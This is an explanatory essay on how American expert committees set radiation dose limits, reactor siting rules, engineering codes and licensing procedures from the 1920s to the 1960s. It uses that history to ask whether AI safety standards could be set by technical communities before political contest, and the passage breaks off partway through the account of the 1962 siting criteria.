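# How experts set nuclear safety standards before political debate, and whether AI safety could follow

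## What is a nuclear safety standard, and who had a say in it?

A nuclear safety standard is a limit, design rule or procedure used to judge whether a reactor, or any work with radiation, is safe enough. Some standards are voluntary and others have the force of law. In the United States, small groups of physicists, physicians and engineers wrote the earliest ones. They began around 1930 with advice for people who worked with X-rays and radium, and moved on to reactors after the Second World War. For much of that time, hardly anyone outside the field took notice. By the early 1970s people were arguing bitterly in public about nuclear safety, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish the agency in charge of it.

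People who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now look to this history for guidance. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue from nuclear power and aviation that voluntary safety initiatives can do useful work in governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A more ambitious reading of the nuclear record makes a claim in three parts:

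1. Technical communities set nuclear standards before political contest over them began.
2. Identifiable conditions made this possible.
3. AI safety could repeat it.

Political contest here means open dispute over a standard among parties, legislators, courts, interest groups or the public. A technical or expert community is a group of specialists who share training, methods and a view of what counts as evidence, and who write standards or advise on them. Even if the history shows that experts set nuclear safety standards before political contest began, it would not support the claim that AI safety could follow the same path if the conditions of 1950 are missing today.

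The first part also calls for caution. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, a commentary from RWTH Aachen, a German university, points out that people negotiated the thresholds between harmful and beneficial uses of nuclear technology, politically and legally as well as technically. The commentary concerns the spread of nuclear weapons, so it bears on reactor safety only indirectly. Still, a number in a safety rule can look like a scientific finding when it is partly the result of negotiation.

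### What the standards guard against

A reactor makes heat by fission, which splits heavy atomic nuclei such as those of uranium-235. The fragments are called fission products, and many are highly radioactive. They normally stay inside the fuel, which sits in thin-walled metal tubes. Most of the danger to the public comes from the chance that fission products escape.

Operators can stop the fission quickly by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. But they cannot stop the fission products from decaying and giving off heat, whereas a coal furnace stops producing heat when its fire goes out. Right after shutdown, this decay heat is roughly 7 percent of the reactor's previous operating power, according to *Decay Heat* (1992), a U.S. Department of Energy handbook chapter. A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat therefore still produces 70.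 This may drop to about 20 megawatts within an hour and 10 within a day, after which it falls much more slowly.

So a reactor needs cooling long after it has stopped. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes and the emergency supply also fails, decay heat can melt the fuel. This is a core meltdown, and the molten fuel may then melt through the steel vessel that holds it. The last barrier is the containment, a strong, nearly gastight building around the reactor. In a typical boiling-water plant, its concrete and steel walls are three to five feet thick, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator since 1975. Experts trusted the containments of the early, smaller reactors to hold even in a meltdown, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). The much larger plants of the later 1960s weakened that trust.

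Radiation injures people by altering the atoms in their cells. Specialists first measured exposure in roentgens, a unit for X-rays and gamma rays, and later in rem, a unit of dose that accounts for biological effect. For X-rays and gamma rays, one roentgen equals one rem. The modern international unit is the sievert, which equals 100 rem. The average American receives about 0.3 rem a year from natural sources, according to the NRC's *Full-Text Glossary*. A worker who receives 5 rem in a year gets about seventeen times that amount.

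### Four kinds of standard

The simplest kind of nuclear safety standard is a dose limit, the most radiation a person should be exposed to. Under rules that took effect in 1961, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran and regulated nuclear energy, limited radiation workers to an average of 5 rem a year and members of the public to 0.5 rem. Anyone with the right instrument can check whether a plant complies. The committees that worked out such limits never presented them as definitive and argued at length over how to derive them.

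A siting rule governs where a reactor may be built. In the 1960s the AEC informally banned "metropolitan siting", meaning reactors inside cities, such as the one a utility wanted to build at Ravenswood in New York. It was more receptive to suburban sites. Even so, utilities could hardly ignore the informal ban, because they needed an AEC licence.

Engineering codes tell a manufacturer how to design, build and inspect a part. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first boiler code in 1914–15. Boilers had exploded in two Massachusetts shoe factories in 1905 and 1906, the governor had demanded action, and Massachusetts and Ohio had begun to write their own laws. According to ASME, the designers of the first commercial reactors relied on its ordinary rules for boilers and pressure vessels. ASME did not publish a code for nuclear vessels, Section III, until 1963, when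 the Yankee plant at Rowe, Massachusetts, had been running for about three years. A special committee drew up the new code, and the *Report on Section III of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* describes its three classes: vessels in the reactor's cooling system, which needed special inspection; containment vessels; and all other vessels.

Finally, review procedures set out what an applicant must submit, who examines it and at what stage. Congress established the main American procedure in 1954, and it had two steps. A utility first applied for a construction permit, with an analysis of the plant's hazards. The AEC's staff examined the application, a panel of outside experts gave a separate opinion, and the commissioners decided. When the plant was complete, the AEC checked it again before granting a licence to load fuel and start up.

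The AEC judged each application on its own because reactor designs differed so much and experience with them was so short. It would issue a conditional permit while technical information was still missing. The applicant had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would run "without undue risk" to the public, a requirement that contained no numbers. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the expert panel, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Once experts have set a dose limit, it can be applied without further judgment from them, but under a review procedure the standard is close to whatever the reviewers find convincing.

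### How advice became law

The first American radiation committee had no legal authority, so hospitals and factories could ignore its recommendations. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, agreed to publish the committee's reports but stipulated that it would not endorse them, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). The committee's recommendations carried weight because people in the field respected its members.

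That changed when an agency with legal power adopted the advice. The AEC applied the committee's worker limits in its own installations, and after 1954 it wrote them into regulations for private companies. It issued a draft in 1955 and put the rules into force in 1957, after which AEC licensees had to obey the limits. The AEC also had to choose where the experts differed. An international committee had proposed one-tenth of the worker limit for large groups of the population, while the American committee had declined to set such a limit for the population as a whole because it wanted to avoid the appearance of a double standard. The AEC wrote a one-tenth limit into its rules for people whom a licensee's operations might affect.

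Engineering codes became law by a different route, called incorporation by reference, in which a regulation names a private document and makes compliance with it compulsory. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists ASME's 1963 nuclear code among these documents. It also lists a 1971 standard on decay heat, still titled "proposed", from a subcommittee of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. The NRC still uses this method. In a 2024 rule, it incorporated new editions of ASME's codes, which it called "voluntary consensus standards", and added conditions of its own.

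The expert panel's advice on individual reactors did not bind the AEC. The commissioners believed they could not delegate decisions that balanced safety against the rest of their programme, and that they should not give the panel's opinions undue weight. In 1956 they voted three to one to permit a novel reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo, although the panel had found too little information to vouch for its safety there.

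More people also had a say in binding rules than in advice. The AEC had to publish each draft rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, and allow thirty days for public comment. Before it published the first drafts, its staff met in March 1955 with four selected groups: utilities, equipment vendors, the chemical industry and research organisations. The four did not include labour unions or the towns near likely sites.

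### The American institutions

In 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member body that had a near-monopoly of nuclear technology and worked mainly on weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage "widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to protect the public from its hazards. Members of Congress had considered dividing these duties between two agencies. But trained people were scarce, and two agencies might have worked against each other while the technology was so young, so the conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback.

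The AEC's double duty shaped the rules from the start. For demonstration reactors, which included all the early power plants, the Act required the AEC to regulate as little as public health and safety allowed. Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, worried in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". That year the AEC set up a single division to license private reactors and promote civilian uses. The group that evaluated reactor hazards had two specialists, an engineer and a physicist, when it joined the division, and fourteen professionals within a year. Walker and Wellock, historians on the NRC's own staff, find that the AEC treated industrial growth as the more immediate need, though they do not accuse it of neglecting safety. They also find that its military, promotional and protective functions proved incompatible in one agency. Congress eventually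 agreed, and the NRC took over regulation on 19 January 1975, according to the NRC's *History*.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC for Congress. It had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could recommend the same bill to both houses at once. Elected politicians had a formal role in nuclear affairs from 1946, before the AEC had issued any reactor rules.

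The Safeguards Committee reviewed reactors for the AEC. Its members were outside experts who worked as part-time consultants. It began in June 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. The AEC added a second committee, on reactor locations, in 1950 and combined the two in July 1953 as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1957 Congress made the merged committee a statutory body and required it to publish its reports, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*.

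Radiation protection had its own, older committees. An international congress of radiologists set up the first in 1928, with five members from different countries. The next year, four professional societies and several makers of X-ray equipment formed an eight-member American counterpart. Lauriston Taylor, a physicist at the Bureau of Standards, chaired the American committee and sat on the international one, which helps explain why the two gave such similar advice. After World War II, the American committee became the National Committee on Radiation Protection, and the international one became the International Commission on Radiological Protection. The American committee guarded its independence, but it gave seats to federal agencies, including the AEC, and let the AEC pay some of its members' travel costs.

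The engineering societies wrote codes through volunteer committees. ASME's volunteers included manufacturers and users of boilers, so the companies that had to follow the code helped write it.

These groups overlapped. McCullough came from the Monsanto Chemical Company, which had offered in 1950 to build nuclear plants at its own expense. In 1956–57, on leave from Monsanto, he was both the AEC's deputy director for hazards evaluation and chairman of the Safeguards Committee, which was meant to give a view independent of the AEC's staff. Mazuzan and Walker note that some committee members were uneasy about his holding both posts.

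Only some of the main nuclear safety standards came before the political debate. The first dose limit and the two-step licence were in place before fallout from nuclear weapons tests made radiation front-page news in the later 1950s. The stricter limits of 1961 and ASME's nuclear code came afterwards.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | Radiologists set up the international radiation protection committee |
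| 1929 | The American committee follows |
| 1934 | The American committee recommends its first numerical dose limit |
| 1946 | Congress creates the AEC and the Joint Committee |
| 1947 | The Safeguards Committee begins work |
| 1954 | The Atomic Energy Act opens nuclear power to private companies and gives the AEC its double duty |
| 1957 | The AEC's first radiation rules take effect; Congress requires public reports from the Safeguards Committee |
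| 1961 | The AEC's stricter dose limits take effect |
| 1963 | ASME publishes its nuclear vessel code; residents protest against the Ravenswood reactor |
| 1974 | Congress votes to abolish the AEC |
| 1975 | The NRC takes over regulation |

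## How were radiation limits set before the public took notice?

Wilhelm Roentgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and within a few years people who worked with them were losing their hair and suffering skin burns. Scientists and physicians soon concluded that heavy doses could cause sterility, bone disease and cancer. The public mostly saw radiation as a marvel. Enthusiasts credited radium, which Pierre and Marie Curie isolated in 1898, with curing blindness, and companies later sold radium solutions as a health tonic. Because specialists were the ones getting hurt, they were the first to ask for protection.

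The German Roentgen Society drew up guidelines for shielding X-ray operators in 1913, and its British counterpart followed in 1915. The international committee of 1928 and the American committee of 1929 also recommended practical safeguards at first, without a numerical limit on exposure. Lauriston Taylor, the American chairman, formed his committee with advice from the field's leaders. Under the plan described in NRC slides, each medical society would name a radiologist and a physicist, and the makers of X-ray equipment would elect two members.

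### The first numbers

Setting a limit on X-ray exposure requires a unit, and there was no agreed one until 1928. Before then, researchers such as Arthur Mutscheller and Rolf Sievert expressed limits as fractions of the dose that reddens skin. In 1928 the world's radiologists adopted the roentgen, a unit based on the electric charge that X-rays release in air.

Six years later, both committees recommended a "tolerance dose", a daily exposure that they considered generally safe for a worker in normal health. The American figure was 0.1 roentgen a day for the whole body, with 5 a day for the fingers. The international figure was 0.2. This looks like a twofold disagreement, but Mazuzan and Walker put it down to rounding: the two groups had calculated similar values from the same thin data. There was also a difference in how people measured. The National Bureau of Standards' *Permissible Dose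 From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, the 1954 handbook in which the American committee explained its reasoning, notes that Europeans counted the radiation scattered back from the body, which raises the reading, while Americans measured in air alone. (The handbook dates the American figure from 1936, as does the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. Mazuzan and Walker give 1934.)

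Radium inside the body needed a separate rule. Workers who painted watch dials with radium had licked their brushes to a point, and some died. Radium settles in bone, and no treatment can remove it. In 1941 the American committee advised that anyone found with more than 0.1 microgram in the body should change jobs at once.

The wartime project to build the atomic bomb adopted the committee's limit for X-rays and gamma rays. For radioactive material inside the body, the project's health staff aimed for no exposure but could not always achieve it.

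### From "tolerance" to "permissible"

The phrase "tolerance dose" suggested that smaller doses did no harm. Geneticists had good reason to doubt this. In fruit fly experiments, the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, no matter how slowly the flies received it, and nobody could find a dose too small to cause any.

After the American committee reorganised in 1946, it asked a subcommittee under G. Failla to rethink the limit. The subcommittee, whose members included the geneticist Hermann Muller, replaced "tolerance dose" with "permissible dose", meaning one that was "not expected to cause appreciable bodily injury" during a person's lifetime, as far as anyone then knew. The new term allowed for the possibility of harm, provided the risk was low enough for the average individual to accept readily. The subcommittee took this to mean about the same risk as in ordinary jobs without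 radiation.

The experts answered that question on the average individual's behalf. The National Bureau of Standards handbook lists 21 members of the main committee in 1954. Nine came from medical and radiological societies, nine from federal agencies, one from the electrical manufacturers' association and none from a trade union. The other two were at-large members.

At a meeting in Chicago in June 1948, the subcommittee cut the limit by half, to 0.3 roentgen a week, or about 15 a year. It applied this figure to the blood-forming organs, because radiologists seemed to die of leukaemia more often than other doctors. It allowed twice as much for skin and for people over 45, who were less likely to have more children.

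Nobody had found injuries among people who had kept to the old limit, but those people had not been exposed for long enough to prove that a lifetime at that level was safe. Experiments with mice and rats also suggested that the margin of safety was smaller than the committee had thought. More people were now working with radiation, and newer machines delivered larger doses to internal organs.

The experts were cautious because they could not measure some of the risks. Radiation-induced cancer and leukaemia might appear only decades after exposure, and some people were much more susceptible than others, but no one could tell who they were. Detecting a small effect on lifespan would take thousands of laboratory animals, and experimenters had used dozens. The committee set the widest safety margins where it knew least. For radioactive substances inside the body, it set some limits at a tenth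 of the value that the data implied.

The committee was cautious, but it did not want figures so low that they would discourage people from using radiation at all. Failla's group also warned against treating every detectable biological change as an injury, since better instruments would keep detecting smaller changes and the limit would have to be cut repeatedly, perhaps for reasons that later proved wrong. The 0.3 figure therefore already included a judgement about the value of using radiation, made by people whose own work depended on radiation.

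The new limit then spread through professional channels. British experts informally agreed to common values in the autumn of 1948. Representatives of the American, British and Canadian atomic programmes accepted the main points at Chalk River, Ontario, in 1949, and the international committee adopted them in 1950. The American committee did not formally publish its recommendations until September 1954, by which time specialists had been using them for years. Hardly anyone else paid attention. Shoe shops still X-rayed customers' feet to check the fit, and in 1953 an American company advertised a contraceptive jelly that contained radium.

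### How independent was the American committee?

The AEC had a strong interest in these limits because it followed them in its own plants. When it heard that the committee might lower the limit, it pressed for advance notice. The committee agreed, though some members were reluctant. In February 1947, the AEC asked to check a handbook on X-ray protection for secrets before it went to print. This time the committee refused. It replied that it would submit material the AEC had a legal duty to protect but that X-rays were none of the AEC's business, and the AEC gave way.

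Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the AEC neither dictated to the committee nor dominated it. That seems fair, though two of the committee's 21 members in 1954 represented the AEC, and one of them, K. Z. Morgan, chaired the subcommittee on radioactive material inside the body.

### Fallout becomes news

On 19 May 1953, an atomic test in Nevada scattered radioactive particles more than a hundred miles from the site. The AEC told the people of St. George, Utah, to stay indoors until the cloud had passed. Sheep farmers in the area reported unusually heavy losses. The following January the AEC announced that radiation was not to blame, without mentioning that some scientists on the inquiry were unsure. The public reaction was mild.

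In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific, and radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 80 to 90 miles away. The crew suffered burns, nausea and hair loss, and one man died within six months, probably from hepatitis caught from a blood transfusion during treatment. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) at first called the explosion "routine", but it had spread high levels of radiation over an area about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. Traces of longer-lived material, including strontium-90, which collects in bone much as calcium does, could travel around the world.

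Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, was confident that the AEC was right to say tests posed little danger. Early in 1955, he asked the National Academy of Sciences for an authoritative study. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for it, and the Academy appointed more than a hundred scientists to six committees. Shields Warren, who led the work on pathology, was also involved in setting limits as a member of the American radiation committee.

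The report came out on 12 June 1956 and found, as Strauss had hoped, that fallout from the tests so far had not created a major health hazard. But the geneticists had concluded that any dose to the reproductive organs did some damage and that the damage added up over the years. In its press release, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) recommended that the average dose to the population's reproductive organs, on top of natural radiation, stay below 10 roentgens from conception to age 30. Medical and dental X-rays already accounted for about three of those 10 roentgens.

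The government reacted calmly. In a letter that July, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) called the Academy's report and a similar British one "competent, well written". Outside the government, *McCall's* magazine ran the cover line "Radioactivity Is Poisoning Your Children", and radiologists complained that patients were refusing X-rays they needed.

### The cut to 5 rem

The international committee met in April 1956, two months before the Academy's report appeared, and lowered the limit for workers to 5 rem a year. It chose the figure to match what the Academy's scientists were about to propose. The American committee issued similar guidelines in January 1957 and a final version in April 1958. Workers could average 5 rem a year, and receive up to 12 in a single year if good records showed their earlier doses had been low enough. People who lived or worked near a radiation source, but outside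 the controlled area, could receive up to a tenth of the worker limit.

Taylor denied that the old limit had been dangerous. He pointed out that most workers received far less than even the new limit allowed. He attributed the cut to the growing use of atomic energy and to a scientific consensus that exposure should be as small as possible. Mazuzan and Walker write that the "public clamor" over radiation also influenced the American committee. So public alarm helped produce the limit of 5 rem a year, which still applies to American workers.

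The AEC could easily accept the lower limit. When Strauss worried about it in June 1956, his fellow commissioner Willard Libby told him that "we now live within this new limit anyhow". The episode is a weak test of the experts' independence because they were not asking the AEC to give anything up.

The law changed more slowly. The AEC had based its first rule, drafted in 1955, on the old limit of 0.3 roentgen a week, so the rule was already out of date when it took effect in February 1957. The AEC proposed the lower limits in April 1959. Many commenters argued that the change was unnecessary, but the AEC kept the new limits, and they took effect on 1 January 1961. For almost four years, American law had allowed workers about three times the dose that the experts recommended.

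The yearly figures in this table assume fifty working weeks.

| Date | Who set the limit | Whole-body limit for workers | Roughly per year | Limit for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | American committee | 0.1 roentgen a day | 30 roentgens | None |
| 1934 | International committee | 0.2 roentgen a day | 50 roentgens | None |
| 1948, published 1954 | American committee | 0.3 roentgen a week | 15 roentgens | None for the whole population |
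| 1950–53 | International committee | 0.3 roentgen a week | 15 roentgens | One tenth, from 1953 |
| 1956 | International committee | 5 rem a year | 5 rem | One tenth |
| 1957 | AEC, in law | 0.3 roentgen a week | 15 roentgens | One tenth, near licensed sites |
| 1958 | American committee | 5 rem a year on average | 5 rem | One tenth, near radiation sources |
| 1961 | AEC, in law | 5 rem a year on average | 5 rem | One tenth, near licensed sites |

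### The linear no-threshold assumption

The later limits rest on an idea that specialists now call the linear no-threshold model. "Linear" means the risk rises in proportion to the dose, so half the dose carries half the risk. "No-threshold" means any dose, however small, carries some risk.

In a modern estimate reported by Scientific American, the NRC calculated that an extra 0.1 rem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent, or 35 more deaths among 10,000 people. Each person would receive 7 rem over 70 years, so one rem per person corresponds to about 5 more deaths per 10,000 people.

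Suppose 10,000 people receive 1 rem each. Multiplying people by dose gives the collective dose, here 10,000 person-rem, and the model predicts 5 deaths. If a million people receive a hundredth of a rem each, the collective dose and the predicted deaths are the same. About 200,000 of that million would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra five. If doses below, say, 2 rem do no harm, the true number of deaths from radiation is zero in both cases.

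Scientists first accepted the model for genetic damage, because the fruit-fly experiments supported it directly. For cancer, most of the evidence came from heavy doses, so estimating the risk at low doses required an assumption. The cautious choice was to extend a straight line down to zero, since a threshold might not exist. Taylor took this view in 1956, when he wrote that people must accept any exposure as harmful and keep it as low as they could without giving up radiation altogether. On this assumption, any limit above zero allows some harm, and whoever sets the limit decides how much. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin later used the same calculation to argue against the AEC's own limits, in a dispute that Walker covers in *Containing the Atom* (1992).

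The model still has opponents. Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025) stresses the model's uncertainty at low doses, proposes dropping the duty to reduce doses that are already below 5 rem a year, and suggests considering a limit of 10 rem. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences …* (2022), published in *Health Physics*, accuses the Academy's genetics panel of misconduct and calls for the Academy to retract the 1956 report. Other critics think the current limits are too lax. *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026), from the campaign group Committee to Bridge the Gap, calls them outdated and "seriously non-protective". According to AIP, a physics organisation, the NRC rejected three petitions against the model in 2021 and, after a 2025 presidential order to reconsider it, still found it "the most appropriate model" in 2026.

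### Congress asks the experts

In 1957 scientists could not agree on whether the model held for cancer, and told Congress so. By that spring, nearly two thousand American scientists had signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition to end bomb tests. Only 17 percent of people polled in April 1955 knew what fallout was, but in May 1957, 52 percent called it a "real danger".

The Joint Committee held hearings on fallout from 27 May to 7 June, under Representative Chet Holifield of California. Holifield (1957) wrote in a letter asking the AEC for help that public understanding of the subject was essential to sound national policy. The witnesses agreed that there was no threshold for genetic damage. They disagreed about whether there was one for cancer and leukaemia, and round-table discussions did not resolve the disagreement.

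Some of the sharpest criticism concerned how the AEC talked about risk. Its officials often compared fallout with everyday dangers like driving or swimming. A. H. Sturtevant, a geneticist, replied that people choose to drive and swim but nobody had chosen fallout, and that a tiny risk to each person could still mean many victims across a population. The physicist Walter Selove thought that an agency responsible for developing weapons would tend to understate the harm from testing them. Muller, who had helped write the 1948 limit, complained that officials had long been reluctant to admit that small doses did damage. He wanted the government to acknowledge the harm and then argue openly that the tests were worth it.

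Senator Clinton Anderson was exasperated by the disagreement among scientists and asked how Congress could get "some sort of answer that the common people can trust." Mazuzan and Walker consider the question unanswerable. More research would have helped, but most of the disagreement was about what risk was worth taking for national security.

Libby, the only scientist among the commissioners, came close to saying the same. He defended the tests and called the hazards of fallout "relatively small". He said the essential question was whether the hazards were tolerable, and that answering it required political and sociological judgement as well as science. Nine years earlier, Failla's subcommittee had settled the same question for radiation workers at a meeting in Chicago.

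## How did reactor experts decide where reactors could be built?

The radiation committees had fifty years of injuries to learn from, but in 1947 Edward Teller's Safeguards Committee had only a few new government reactors to learn from. The AEC still wanted the committee's advice on the hazards of every reactor it planned to build.

Engineers had usually made machines safer by trial and error. Teller thought this method had served American industry well but would not work for reactors, because the errors could be too large. A manufacturing fault in a car might kill up to ten people, and a fault in an aeroplane's safety devices 150. A reactor that released its radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. He recalled, in a passage that Mazuzan and Walker quote, that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic". McCullough, who later chaired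 the committee, compared the hazard to making explosives and virulent poison under one roof. A runaway chain reaction could burst the reactor and scatter its radioactive fission products.

### Accidents on paper

Teller called the committee's procedure simple. The designers of each reactor had to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it. The committee then went through the plan, looking for a plausible accident more serious than any the designers had discussed. If the members found one, they judged the analysis inadequate. In Teller's experience, the discussion usually made designers cautious enough for the committee to tell the AEC that the reactor would be sufficiently safe.

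The first engineer on the committee rejected this. He told Teller that safeguards should be based on experience rather than theory, and that reactors were too new for anyone to set them. He resigned after the first meeting, citing the pressure of other duties. His objection had merit, because a review of this kind covers only the accidents that somebody thinks of and gives little idea of how likely they are. But engineers could get the experience he wanted only by running reactors, and in the meantime someone had to decide where to put them.

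The procedure uncovered new dangers at Hanford, the site in Washington state where the AEC made plutonium for weapons. According to Nuclear News (2021), the committee learned of hazards there that might cause a more powerful reactor runaway than anyone had imagined.

By 1951 the AEC required designers to write a hazards summary report. They had to describe the reactor and its safety mechanisms, list every known hazard, and show the experiments, calculations and assumptions behind their assessment. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and what damage it would do. For the site, they reported where spilled liquids would drain, what earthquakes of different strengths might do, how the weather would affect a release, and which towns, factories and defence installations lay within range. After the staff read the report, the committee called in the designers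 if the reactor was a new type or raised a major problem.

The first civilian reactor went through this process at North Carolina State College, on a busy campus. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* reports that the committee asked about a runaway reaction, a large release caused by fire, sabotage or earthquake, and leaks in everyday use. The college chose a type of reactor whose physics strongly limited any runaway, and supporters called it "student-proof". The college also added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding. It could not commit money without early approval, but it had no finished design for the committee to approve. The AEC therefore let construction start once the college had dealt with the most important safety issues, but withheld the fuel until the college had answered every remaining question and passed a final inspection.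 The reactor started up in September 1953. Congress wrote a similar two-step process into law the following year.

Reviews like these slowed projects down, and Teller's friends called his group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention".

### Ten megawatts, one mile

By 1948 the committee also had a rule of thumb for sites. It gave the size of the exclusion area, the land around a reactor that the operator controls and where nobody may live:

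exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, roughly three times the electricity a plant can make from it. For a 10-megawatt reactor, the square root of 10,000 kilowatts is 100, so the radius is 1 mile. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, which could supply about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, the square root of 3 million is about 1,732, so the radius is just over 17 miles.

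The committee assumed the worst accident it could think of in a reactor without a containment, since the early government reactors had none. Half of the fission products would escape in a spreading cloud. The formula allowed for the weather and for the time people would need to get away. Someone at the edge of the exclusion area would still receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, about a thousand times what the average American now gets from natural sources in a year. The committee was relying on such an accident being very unlikely.

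The committee called the land around the exclusion area the hazard area. People could live there, but it should contain no large town or important industrial centre. The committee gave no formula for its size, because hills, rivers, winds and earthquake faults made the danger different in each direction.

The formula suited the AEC's big sites in Washington state, South Carolina and Idaho, where land was plentiful, but it did not suit electric utilities. Because the radius rises with the square root of the power, the area rises by about 200 acres for each megawatt. The 3,000-megawatt reactor would need an empty circle of about 940 square miles, roughly three times the land area of New York City. Utilities also had to pay for transmission lines, so they wanted their plants as close as possible to the cities that bought the power.

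### Containment takes the place of distance

The solution, enclosing the reactor in a containment structure, came from a submarine project. In the early 1950s, the AEC built a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. Its General Electric designers enclosed it in a large steel shell. Soon afterwards, the AEC's Argonne laboratory, near Chicago, put a research reactor inside a gastight concrete building. Westinghouse made containment a major feature of Shippingport, the AEC's first large power station, in a fairly populous part of Pennsylvania. After that, nearly all American power reactors had containment, except for a few experimental reactors at remote sites and some gas-cooled reactors.

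Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in February 1956 that "safe containment" would probably replace or supplement isolation. On the same day, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper wrote to the Safeguards Committee to ask whether Shippingport endangered its neighbours and whether isolation might be wiser. Commissioner Willard Libby replied for the AEC that an absolutely safe reactor was no more possible than an absolutely safe oil refinery. He said the AEC would accept a site near a densely populated area if reviewers were satisfied that the containment would hold back any significant release. The site would still have to be at a "reasonable distance" from major centres, for which Libby gave no figure.

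Within weeks the AEC issued construction permits for Dresden in Illinois, Indian Point in New York and the fast reactor near Detroit. Indian Point was 24 miles from New York City. The 1948 formula gave an exclusion radius of 7.6 miles for its 585 megawatts of heat, but the actual radius was 0.3 miles. The utility compensated for the smaller radius with a double containment.

By then the AEC had accepted containment as a substitute for distance without ever specifying how much distance a given level of containment could replace. Late in 1957 the committee accepted a 60-megawatt test reactor three miles from Sandusky, Ohio, but said it would have preferred a less populated site.

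### Elk River

In 1958 a rural cooperative wanted to build a 58-megawatt reactor near the small town of Elk River, Minnesota. Its analysis assumed that the core would melt completely and release all its radioactive iodine into the containment, and that some of the iodine would then leak out. A person who stood in the path of the cloud for eight hours at the edge of the exclusion area would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid, the gland where the body collects iodine.

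The AEC's staff and the committee both thought this was much too high to accept as a standard. They looked for design changes and research that might lower the true figure, then recommended the site anyway. The committee said it was not "desirable" to put such a reactor so close to a growing community. It made approval conditional on more land for the exclusion area and a containment that met its specified leak rate, and admitted that it had relaxed its earlier practice.

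The commissioners asked the committee to compare Elk River with three sites they had already approved. The request led the members to discuss at length how they had been judging sites. They had always assumed that the worst plausible accident would happen, and had never worked out how likely it was. At Elk River, such an accident might expose about twenty-five people to the full 4,800 rem. The committee did not settle whether that was acceptable if the chance was small enough.

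At a subcommittee meeting in New York that November, Willard Connor, a member, proposed that almost everyone near a reactor should have a reasonable chance of escaping serious injury. To apply that standard, designers would need to know how large an emergency dose a person could receive without serious injury. Clifford Beck, head of the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, said he would worry about anyone receiving more than 25 rem to the whole body or 200 to the thyroid in eight hours. The subcommittee's chairman, Kenneth Osborn, wondered whether such a wide margin would mean "overprotection in this industry". The committee told the commissioners that it had judged the sites by a consistent philosophy, but the commissioners wanted written guidelines.

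### The first draft fails

Beck had a list of siting factors ready early in 1959. When a committee member suggested a quantitative method, Connor replied that nobody would make such a calculation work in his lifetime. The AEC published Beck's list for comment that May. It set an exclusion distance of at least a quarter of a mile, rising to between half and three-quarters of a mile for large reactors. Large reactors should also be 10 to 20 miles from large cities, according to the list.

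Utilities and manufacturers criticized the proposal. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison thought it too vague. "Is Dresden a large power reactor?" he asked, since it was large in 1959 but would soon look small. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison, which was building Indian Point, thought fixed numbers would hold back progress. Others feared that the public would remember the distances and forget the qualifications. The industry's trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, resolved that it was too early for any firm rule, and the AEC withdrew the proposal.

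The AEC's staff informally turned down a site for a small reactor at Jamestown, New York, and the city complained that the AEC was applying requirements that had not existed when talks began. The Joint Committee took up the complaint. At hearings in April 1960, the AEC's chairman, John McCone, promised the Joint Committee that written criteria would soon be ready. McCullough told the same hearings that his own committee had held off on written criteria because it feared they "would acquire a sanctity beyond their value", but that it now agreed they were needed.

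### The maximum credible accident

Before Beck could calculate distances, he needed to know what accident to plan for. Reviewers settled on the maximum credible accident, the worst accident they considered plausible. In practice, they took the single equipment failure or operating error that would release the most fission products. This was a compromise between planning for the worst conceivable accident, which would have put reactors hundreds of miles from any population, and trusting safety equipment to cope with everything, which would have let them approve any site.

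For reactors cooled by ordinary water, the reviewers' "maximum" accident was the complete rupture of a large pipe. They assumed that the cooling water would flash into steam and escape, the fuel would melt, and part of the fission products would enter the containment, which would hold. This last assumption mattered most, because it meant that nearly all the radioactive material would stay inside the building. It also limited the "maximum" accident to one that their main safeguard could survive. The much larger reactors of the later 1960s would cast doubt on whether the containment would hold.

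Beck's draft drew three boundaries around the reactor. Their names changed, but the dose limits survived into the final rule, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962):

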